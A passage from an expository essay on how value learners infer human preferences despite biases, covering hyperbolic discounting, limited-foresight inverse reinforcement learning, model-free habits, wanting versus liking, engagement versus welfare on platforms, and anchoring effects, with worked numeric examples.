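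With the correct planner, the method could recover most of the biases. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, its estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. Ignoring a parked car is so dangerous that drivers tend to notice it whatever their bias, so this bias rarely affects their behaviour and is hard to measure. The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, where about 12 minutes of driving was enough.

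But all of these drivers were simulated, and the researchers supplied the true rewards. Like the tennis study, this solves for one unknown by fixing another. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work. Rawat and Rust describe an approach that estimates both, which was tested on YouTube comments. It assumes that getting information takes effort and that people acquire the best amount given that effort, which is again a strong assumption about how they think.

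### Temptation and time

People also change their minds as a reward gets closer. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of this. The present value of a reward R after a delay D is

$$V = \frac{R}{1+kD}$$

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day. If a woman can have 6 now or 10 tomorrow, she compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and takes the 6. If she can have 6 in five days or 10 in six days, she compares 6/6 = 1 with 10/7 ≈ 1.43 and chooses the 10. If she is free to reconsider, she will switch to the smaller reward half a day before it arrives.

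The usual alternative is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. It can't produce this reversal, because an extra five days reduces both values in the same proportion. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would infer from her first choice that the daily factor is below 0.6, and from her second that it is above 0.6. It would have to treat at least one choice as noise.

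Her choices over several steps also depend on whether she foresees her own change of mind. A naive agent plans as if her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated agent knows she will be more impatient when the reward is close and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walker on a small grid of streets, who can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut chain. To reuse the numbers above, count steps instead of days and suppose one doughnut shop is five steps away and worth 6, while the café is one step further along the same street and worth 10. At the start, the café is worth 1.43 to the walker and the doughnut 1. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café 5. A naive walker therefore sets out for the café but ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated walker foresees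 this and takes a detour around the doughnut shop. Even if the detour makes the trip eight steps long, the café is worth 10/9 to her at the start, which is still more than the doughnut's 1.

A learner that allows only for random noise can't explain the naive walker's route. She should have gone to the other doughnut shop if she wanted a doughnut, since it was slightly closer to where she started, and she shouldn't have stopped at all if she wanted the café.

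### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues' learner considers many possible walkers. They differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether they discount hyperbolically. The hyperbolic discounters also vary in how impatient they are and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer all these features at once.

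From the naive route, the learner infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, but not enough to resist the doughnut. With the numbers above, the café must be worth between 7 and 12 to her. If it were worth less than 7, she would not have headed for it, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the doughnut shop. Her lapse is therefore good evidence of how much she likes the café, as long as the learner has the right planner.

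The sophisticated walker's detour is more ambiguous. If the noodle shop was closed, she may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. Her desire for noodles and her belief about the shop have to be inferred together, because her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

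The same detour explains why, in the example with three meals, the joint learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. The agent took the long way round on her one visit there. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, but the joint learner can treat it as an effort to avoid temptation. The less noise the joint learner assumed at the outset, the higher the probability was.

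Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café twice before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner also rated temptation below the other two, because it explains the route only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

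In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three meals, and 54 per cent of them said that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the learner's 0.59, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. The result does suggest that people don't simply count meals. But agreement with human judges can't show that an inference is correct, since the agent was a drawing and had no real preferences to infer. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

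### Long delays and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans apply the same kind of model to procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing it lowers her utility by 1 unit, whichever day she chooses, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability, after six days, to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the learner attributes her earlier behaviour to randomness, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant relying on the first learner might stop reminding her on the sixth day, when she most needed the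 reminder.

Long plans can make a person's values hard to infer even when the person isn't impatient. Suppose a man spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, a learner that models him as enjoying boring work will predict 99 per cent of his actions correctly. A learner that models his goal correctly could get all 100 days right, but a few small errors about how he pursues it would give it the lower score. If the designers choose between the two by predictive accuracy, they may choose the one that is completely wrong about what he wants.

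The details of his work might reveal his motive, since someone who studies to pass an exam does it differently from someone who studies for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this inference is reasonable but not reliable. They note that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism, as when language models that ignored the tree structure of grammar outperformed those that included it.

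The available data make the problem worse. Many records are short snapshots of many different people, which makes it hard to see any one person's plan unfold. Election polls have a similar limitation. If a candidate gains two points between polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Some internet companies follow individuals for years, but mostly online. They may have a record of a student reading her course notes every evening, but no record of the exam or the job it led to.

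### Planning only a few steps ahead

A person may also fail to consider distant rewards. Suppose one path leads to a reward of 5 after two steps, and another leads to a reward of 20 after four. Someone who looks only two steps ahead will take the first path, and a learner that assumes she looked further will conclude that she prefers the reward of 5. This differs from impatience, because telling her about the 20 would probably change her mind. Someone who knows about the larger reward but can't resist the nearer one needs different help, such as a route that avoids the nearer reward.

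According to Rawat and Rust, relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), is one recent attempt. They cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure, and stopped exploring a sequence of moves once it involved a large loss. They also note that for Google Maps, an IRL model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with unlimited foresight.

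Their method learns a single reward function and trains several simulated players to pursue it. Each player adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. Another component weights the players according to the current situation, so the method can represent someone who looks further ahead in some situations than in others.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The players looked 2 to 10 steps ahead in the first task and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds of driving) in the second. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's in episodes not used for training.

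| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, mixture depends on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Imitation with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Modelling limited foresight clearly improved the predictions. In the road crossing task, a single fixed depth of foresight accounted for more than half of the gain over standard IRL. On the highway, most of the gain came from using several depths and letting the mixture vary.

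But the inferred reward function hardly changed. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that their method and standard IRL assigned to the same actions. The average correlation was about 0.75 for the road crossing task and 0.86 for the highway task. Running the same method twice gave similar correlations, about 0.80 and 0.87 for the new method and 0.85 and 0.83 for standard IRL. Replacing the planner therefore changed the rewards no more than rerunning the program did in the highway task, and only slightly more in the road crossing task. The improvement in prediction came mainly from a better account of how people plan.

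This is only limited evidence that a learner can get foresight wrong and still find out what people want. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the two methods could be making the same mistake. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves plenty of room for disagreement about particular actions. The tasks last seconds, so they can't show what happens when someone fails to think about the next ten years.

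The last row of the table is another reason not to judge a reward function by predictive accuracy. The most accurate method copied the participants and had no reward function. But the inferred rewards contain information that copying misses. Kim and colleagues divided the road crossing task into ten types of situation, according to where the pedestrian was and how close the nearest car was. In six of them, participants stood still more often than they moved forward, yet both IRL methods assigned a higher reward to moving forward in all ten. Under the inferred rewards, participants waited because of what would happen next, not because they preferred standing at the roadside.

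It is less clear whether the inferred planning depth measures anything real about a person. Kim and colleagues checked it against questionnaires. In the road crossing task, more anxious participants varied their depth less, with a correlation of about −0.3, but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores on the task. On the highway, more impulsive participants changed their depth more when another car was close, but the estimates of that change agreed only weakly from one training run to the next. Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to put the same people under time pressure and see whether their inferred depth falls.

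## Several valuation systems and what decides between them

The toy agent's three orderings all rank outcomes, and each has one vote. Neuroscientists have long suspected that people also choose by combining several valuations, but of the systems they propose, one evaluates outcomes, another evaluates actions, and a third responds to cues without evaluating either. Each system's influence on a choice may also vary with practice, effort and time pressure.

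### Three proposed systems

Model-based valuation predicts what an action would lead to and how much the person would want it. Its inputs are a learned model of the world and the person's current needs. Its output is a value for each action, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q_{MB}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a woman can press a lever that delivers food half the time, and the food is worth 20 to her when she is hungry. Pressing is then worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. After a large meal the food is worth nothing to her, so the model-based value of pressing drops to 0 before she touches the lever again.

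Model-free valuation skips the prediction. It stores one number for each action in each situation and corrects that number after each attempt. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual rule, which in its simplest form is

$$\delta = r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here r is the reward the person has just received, and Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of her next action. The prediction error δ is how much better or worse things went than the stored value predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct. (The full rule also passes part of each correction back to earlier actions.) Nothing follows the lever press, so the middle term is zero. If the stored value is 8 and α is 0.1, a press that delivers food worth 20 raises the stored value to 9.2, and a press that delivers nothing lowers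 it to 7.2. Over many presses, the stored value settles around 10.

That 10 is the value of pressing the lever and contains no record of the food. It would be the same if the lever had paid out money that the woman valued equally. Stored action values therefore don't rank outcomes, so they could not serve as one of the toy agent's orderings. The 10 also doesn't change when she eats a meal, because the rule corrects the value of pressing only after she presses.

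Pavlovian responses are movements towards something attractive or away from something threatening, whether or not the movement helps. A signal that has come before such things triggers the same responses. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food cup that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. They could have eaten by backing off, but they kept chasing the cup.

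*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which young children make a similar mistake. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the tray she doesn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five. Psychologists use the task to measure self-control, so it offers only suggestive evidence about Pavlovian responses. But a learner that knew the rule and assumed the children were choosing well would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

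Go/no-go experiments test for the same pull in adults. In a typical version, four pictures appear one at a time, and the participant learns by trial and error whether to press a button or hold still for each. For two of the pictures the correct response earns a reward, and for the other two it avoids a loss. One picture of each kind requires pressing and the other requires holding still. People learn to press more easily than to hold still when the correct response earns a reward, and the reverse is true when it avoids a loss.

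A common model of these results adds a share of the picture's value to the value of pressing. Suppose a picture that promises a reward is worth 6 units and the share is one half, so pressing gains 3 units. Someone who has correctly learned that holding still is 2 units better will usually press anyway and miss the reward. A learner that left out this term might infer that she didn't care about the reward, when the prospect of the reward made her press.

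### One lever, two values

Suppose the woman has eaten, and her choice depends on a weighted average of the model-based value (weight 0.6) and the model-free value (weight 0.4). Resting has a value of 3 in both systems.

| | Model-based value | Model-free value | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Rest | 3 | 3 | 3 |

She presses the lever although she no longer wants food and does not enjoy pressing levers. A learner that assumes one reward function and knows that pressing brings food will conclude that she still wants food. If the learner allows rewards for actions as well as for outcomes, it may conclude instead that she enjoys pressing levers.

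This error arises because the stored value is attached to an action and is out of date. Combining two systems isn't enough to cause it. If both systems evaluated outcomes according to the woman's current needs and had fixed weights, the weighted average would itself be a reward function that the learner could find, though it might not be a good measure of what she wants.

Other evidence would show that the woman is not hungry. If someone offered her the food directly, she would refuse it, because she has no stored value for that situation. Watching her for longer might also help. If she eats what the lever delivers and gets nothing from it, each press lowers the stored value by a tenth, from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.3. She rests once it falls below 7.5, so she stops after three presses. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, she would press 29 times before stopping, and a learner that saw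 only those presses would have no reason to doubt that she was hungry.

### Looking for habits in rats and people

The satiation in this example comes from a standard experiment called outcome devaluation. Rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat as much of it as they like or by making them ill after they eat it. The rats then return to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that they can't learn from tasting the food there. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats with moderate training press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. Researchers call such behaviour a habit, and many explain it by model-free learning.

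The same effect has been surprisingly hard to show in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 participants to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three days, and then fed each participant one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, but the three-day group did not. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits by longer training in five experiments, including two replications of Tricomi's, and failed every time. In one replication, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900. When one snack lost its appeal, pressing for it fell by 0.40 presses a second in the three-day group and 0.24 in the one-day group. A habit should have made the drop smaller in the three-day group, not larger, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

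Two later replications also found no effect of longer training. Most participants in both groups barely changed their pressing after the meal, and the researchers suggested that one day was already enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They might not have eaten until they were full, or might have been saving food for later.

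To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day. Statistical clustering separated 71 participants who clearly adjusted their responses from 36 who adjusted less. The 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, although it now cost them money, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The two earlier datasets showed a similar link between continued pressing and continued liking for the snack. These analyses were exploratory, and the correlation in the new experiment was only 0.32, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all the differences between participants, but it plausibly explains many of the apparent habits.

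The learner in the lever example mistook a stored value for a want. If Vázquez-Millán and colleagues are right, experienced researchers made the opposite mistake and took a want for a habit, even though they had designed the rewards themselves. The presses look the same in both cases, and asking the participants how much they liked the outcome distinguished them.

Other recent experiments give mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. Participants with three days of training reduced their key presses just as much as those with less. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), participants played a game on their phones, and longer training did make them less sensitive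 to devaluation. The task in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses within an hour, but its first version excluded about half the participants, and nobody has yet checked whether it measures the same thing as other habit tests.

These failures are not enough to conclude that people don't have habits, because a few days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of lighting a cigarette after dinner, and people in a laboratory can usually stop and think before they respond. The failures do show that researchers can't yet rely on repetition to produce in people the behaviour that the rat experiments predict.

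### The two-step task

Another experiment tested what people learn from an unusual event. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each played 201 rounds of a game. In each round they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each with a chance of paying out money. These chances changed slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

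Suppose a player picks the left symbol, arrives at the screen that usually follows the right symbol, and wins. Model-free learning raises the stored value of the left symbol, because choosing it ended in a win, so a model-free player is more likely to choose left again. Model-based valuation raises the value of the second screen, and the right symbol is more likely to lead there, so a model-based player is more likely to switch.

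Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Fourteen of the 17 players were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, whichever screen they had reached. Ten showed the model-based pattern, in which the effect of a win depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. When they fitted a weighted average of the two kinds of value to each player's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. With those weights, the lever in the earlier example would score 6.1 for a woman who wasn't hungry at all.

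The researchers also scanned the players' brains. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward, to follow only the model-free prediction error. Instead it reflected a mixture of both kinds of value, with a larger planning component in players whose choices relied more on planning. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner, though their experiment went on to make the two-system account popular.

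Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) used simulations in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* to show that players who plan with a wrong idea of the game can also look model-free. Their simulated players were all purely model-based. One type believed a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned much more from a usual screen than from an unusual one, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The standard analysis misclassified both as mixtures of the two systems.

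The second type causes the error because its learning rate is 0.8 after a usual transition and 0.2 after an unusual one. Each symbol leads to its own screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent, so raising a screen's value by one unit favours the symbol that usually leads there by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Suppose a win exceeds expectations by 0.5. After a usual transition, the screen's value rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which favours repeating the first choice by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After an unusual one, it rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which favours switching by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. These effects would cancel if the learning rates were equal. Here, averaged equally over the two transitions, a win favours repetition by 0.06, and the analysis treats a general tendency to repeat wins as the sign of model-free learning.

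Feher da Silva and Hare then gave 45 people a version of the game with a story, about either magic carpets or spaceships, that explained why the unusual transitions happened. The median model-based weights were 0.76 and 0.79, compared with 0.39 in Daw's experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. In the full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they report that many participants misunderstood the game in important ways, and that with better instructions, choices showed little or no simple model-free influence.

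Another group later ran the magic-carpet game with 59 people and the same instructions, and again found a mixture of the two patterns. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the game made no real difference. Better instructions probably increase planning, but they may not make people rely on planning alone.

The opposite error is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare showed that fairly small changes to the game can make purely model-free players produce the supposed sign of planning. The weights therefore depend on the planner researchers assume, just as an inferred reward function does.

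### Is it really two systems?

If model-free learning produces habits, people who look more model-free in one test should look more habitual in another. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-game experiment, model-free learning was instead associated with flexible, goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was related to neither habitual nor goal-directed behaviour. A single exploratory result is weak evidence, but it counts against using "habit" and "model-free" interchangeably.

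The two kinds of learning also seem to influence each other. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* reports that people use their model of a situation to infer which action to credit for a reward, and that this inference affects which stored value changes. In contrast, the toy agent counts each ordering as a separate vote, and no ordering can change another.

A brain could also use an intermediate system, which stores predictions of the situations that usually follow an action and combines them with the current value of those situations when choosing. A woman who chose this way would stop pressing the lever as soon as she had eaten. But if someone rewired the lever so that it no longer led to food, she would keep pressing until she had updated her stored predictions, even if she already knew enough to work out the change. Behavioural experiments have found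 some evidence of this mixture of flexibility and rigidity. Outcome devaluation would not detect the rigidity, because it changes only the value of the food.

For a value learner, the number of valuation systems matters less than the fact that some influences on choice don't depend on what the person currently wants from the outcome. Most researchers on both sides would accept that such influences exist, but they disagree about what the influences are and how strong they are. A learner would need to know both to correct for them.

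### What decides between the systems

The main theories of arbitration, the process that determines which system has more influence, predict that each system's weight changes. If they are right, a learner can't rely on a single estimate of the weights.

One theory is that the brain gives more weight to whichever value is more reliable. A woman who has just found the lever has little experience to average, so she does better by reasoning from what she knows about it. After thousands of presses her stored value is precise, while a long chain of predictions can still go wrong at any step. Control should therefore shift towards stored values with practice, as it does in the rats.

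Another theory is that planning takes effort, which can outweigh its benefit. Suppose the woman is hungry on nine visits to the lever out of ten. On those visits, planning would only confirm that she should press. On the tenth, it would lead her to rest, which is worth 3 units more than pressing for food she doesn't want. Planning on every visit therefore gains her an average of 0.3 units per visit. If the effort of planning outweighs that gain, she does better to press without thinking. Pressing after a meal is then a mistake on that visit, but it comes from a sensible policy. An assistant could help by telling her when she isn't hungry, which would take no effort on her part, but urging her to think harder every time would leave her worse off.

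The two-step results may partly reflect this trade-off. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022), the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and a newer version rewards planning more. In *When models matter* (2025), Held, Lesage and colleagues report that the demands of the environment influence which kind of control people use. A low model-based weight in the original game doesn't show that someone would choose a house or a career in the same way.

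Time pressure should also favour stored values, because planning takes longer. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on a trained response when they had to answer quickly but responded flexibly when they had more time. However, *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that two ways of testing this gave different results.

The evidence about stress is also mixed. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which stress made people less sensitive to devaluation, and one of the later replications found more apparent habits among people who reported more stress. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked for that association and did not find it. Hunger may matter too, since *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (2021) found that it improved reinforcement-driven choices in the two-step task but not planned ones.

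Unlike the toy agent's fixed votes, changing weights can reverse a choice between the same two options. The woman at the lever, who isn't hungry, presses whenever the stored value has a weight above 0.3. If its weight is 0.2 when she has plenty of time, pressing scores 2 and she rests. If it rises to 0.4 when she is in a hurry, pressing scores 4 and she presses, even though what she values hasn't changed.

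A noisy-rational learner that observed her equally often in both situations would infer that she valued pressing and resting equally, and would predict that she was as likely to do one as the other in each situation. If it observed her mostly in a hurry, it would infer that she preferred pressing. An app that people open mainly while waiting for a bus would collect similarly skewed data.

Some recent IRL methods allow an agent's rewards to change over time. They might describe a thirsty mouse in a maze with one reward function for reaching water and another for exploring, and infer from its path how much each mattered at each moment. This is an improvement for animals and people whose goals change, but each reward function still describes something the agent is pursuing. Such a method could represent the woman's stored value only as an intermittent goal of pressing the lever.

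### Wanting and liking

In the example so far, food has had a single value to the woman at any given moment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that reward has at least two parts, which he calls wanting and liking. Wanting is the pull towards something, similar to appetite or craving, and liking is the pleasure of having it.

The main evidence that wanting and liking are separate is that experimenters can change one without changing the other. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will not go and get food. But when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they still make the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste, so they appear to like the sugar without wanting it. A person with an addiction may be in the opposite state, craving a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

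Wanting can also change without new experience. Sotala describes an experiment on rats that normally disliked and avoided an intensely salty taste. After researchers deprived them of salt, the rats both wanted and liked the taste, and they wanted it before they had tried it while deprived. A simple stored value can't explain this, because every earlier taste had been unpleasant. So wanting differs from model-free valuation, even though both can lead people to do things they get little from.

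Choices give more direct evidence of wanting than of liking. A smoker who craves cigarettes but barely enjoys them may buy as many as someone who enjoys every one. Sotala suggests that a value learner should focus on liking, because wanting something without liking it looks more like a compulsion than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. One difficulty is that someone who sits up all night with a sick child probably doesn't enjoy it, but would be appalled if an assistant treated it as a compulsion.

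### When more engagement means less welfare

Online platforms face all of this on a large scale when they infer what users want from how long they stay, and they also choose what users see next. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading them, not from greed.

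Kleinberg and colleagues describe a platform's user as two decision-makers. System 1 reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account how long system 1 is likely to keep the user there. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, an assumption similar to the proposal that a value learner should trust only the model-based system.

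A visit has two phases. At first the user gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested, so this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but each item still has a probability p of hooking system 1. That keeps her there for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of them costs her W. Her expected welfare S and session length T are

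$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, like that of crisps a guest keeps eating without meaning to. The table shows the effect of a platform increasing p when v is 4, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
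|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform measures only engagement, the middle column. Engagement rises steadily, which looks like success, until the user suddenly quits. It peaks when p is just under 0.94, the value at which a visit is worth zero to her.

More detailed data on session lengths wouldn't necessarily help. In the second row, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. Swapping them gives content that hooks system 1 more often and interests system 2 for a shorter time. Because the formula for session length treats the two phases symmetrically, every length is as likely as before, and the average is still six items. But her welfare per visit falls from 14 to 2.

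Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the most engagement is worse for the user than other available content, it must be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when a short one would have been enough. For example, suppose p is zero for two guides. The short one, with v = 6 and q = 0.5, takes two items and is worth 10 to her, while the drawn-out one, with v = 2 and q = 0.8, takes five items and is worth 5. This can happen without any conflict between systems, so a platform could eliminate compulsive scrolling and still be wrong to maximise engagement.

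Engagement is a good guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all items have about the same value. Minimising moreishness isn't always best, because the same qualities may appeal to both systems. If an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 4 + p, welfare grows from 15 to about 16.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero near p = 0.95, where engagement is again at its maximum.

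Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from a real platform. They assume that the items are independent and that users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit, which many people can't. If users underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep coming back to a platform that makes them worse off, instead of warning of the problem by quitting.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users how long they want to stay and compare the answers with how long they actually stay. For the two kinds of content that both produce six-item visits, users would say, on average, that they want to see five items of one kind and two of the other.

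## Preferences that form and change during choice

People often seem to work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and the way of asking can affect the answer. Their preferences also change with age, hunger and experience. The three-ordering agent's rankings, by contrast, are complete and fixed. An AI system that tries to learn people's preferences may also change them.

### Answers that depend on the question

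In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. Many preferred to play the one with a high chance of a modest prize, yet put a higher price on the one with a low chance of a large prize. A value learner would rank the safer gamble first if it watched these people choose, but second if it watched them set prices. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review many such findings in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that asking about a preference affects how it forms.

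Judging options one at a time can also give a different result from comparing them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, cite an experiment about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who saw them side by side favoured the second. The usual explanation is that a number of jobs is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with. If that is right, the side-by-side judgement is probably the better guide to what voters want.

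Deciding which answer to trust is harder when a third option reverses a choice between two others. Discover's *Predictably Irrational, behavioral economics in 13 chapters* describes students choosing a subscription to *The Economist*. Most chose internet access for $59 over print and internet for $125. When the menu also included print alone for $125, most chose print and internet. Print alone makes the combined subscription look like a good deal because it offers less for the same price. Neither the noisy-rational formula nor the three-ordering agent can reliably produce this reversal.

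### Random numbers and orderly prices

Ariely and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant number could affect how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Some of the purchases were real, so misstating their maximum could cost them money. The table shows the average maximum price for four of the products.

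| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the rare wine above the average one.

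Ariely and colleagues propose that a person starts with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman might pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her number is 25. Her preferences don't settle whether to pay $25 for the average bottle. If she happens to say yes, the average wine is then worth at least $25 to her, so the rare wine must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent because she remembers the first one, which could have gone either way.

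The students might have partly remembered what wine and keyboards cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues next used something with no market price, a high-pitched noise played through headphones. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some participants answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others answered one about 50 cents. They all then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times each. On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents and the 50-cent group asked for 60. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, even though participants heard the noise again whenever they won a round.

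Competition didn't remove the effect in another experiment, where 53 students in small groups bid against each other for paid turns at listening and the lowest bidders won. The hypothetical question mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar.

| Average bid for | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students asked about 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| Students asked about a dollar | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

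Over time the bids within each small group drew closer together, but the two rows of the table did not.

Suppose an assistant learned from these bids and could accept offers on a student's behalf. If someone offered a dollar for listening to a minute of noise, the assistant would accept for a typical student in the first row and refuse for one in the second, although the two presumably dislike the noise equally. The assistant couldn't detect the problem from the data, because each student asked for more money to hear more noise, as someone with a stable reward function would.

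Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *Replicating anchoring effects* reports that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on lotteries. In a later experiment, researchers asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a visibly random price, and the price did not affect their valuations. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one prominent "failure to replicate" was entirely consistent with the original finding. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the record for preferences as inconsistent, whereas random numbers reliably shift people's estimates of facts. The threefold differences among the 55 business students are therefore probably not typical.

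### Choice blindness

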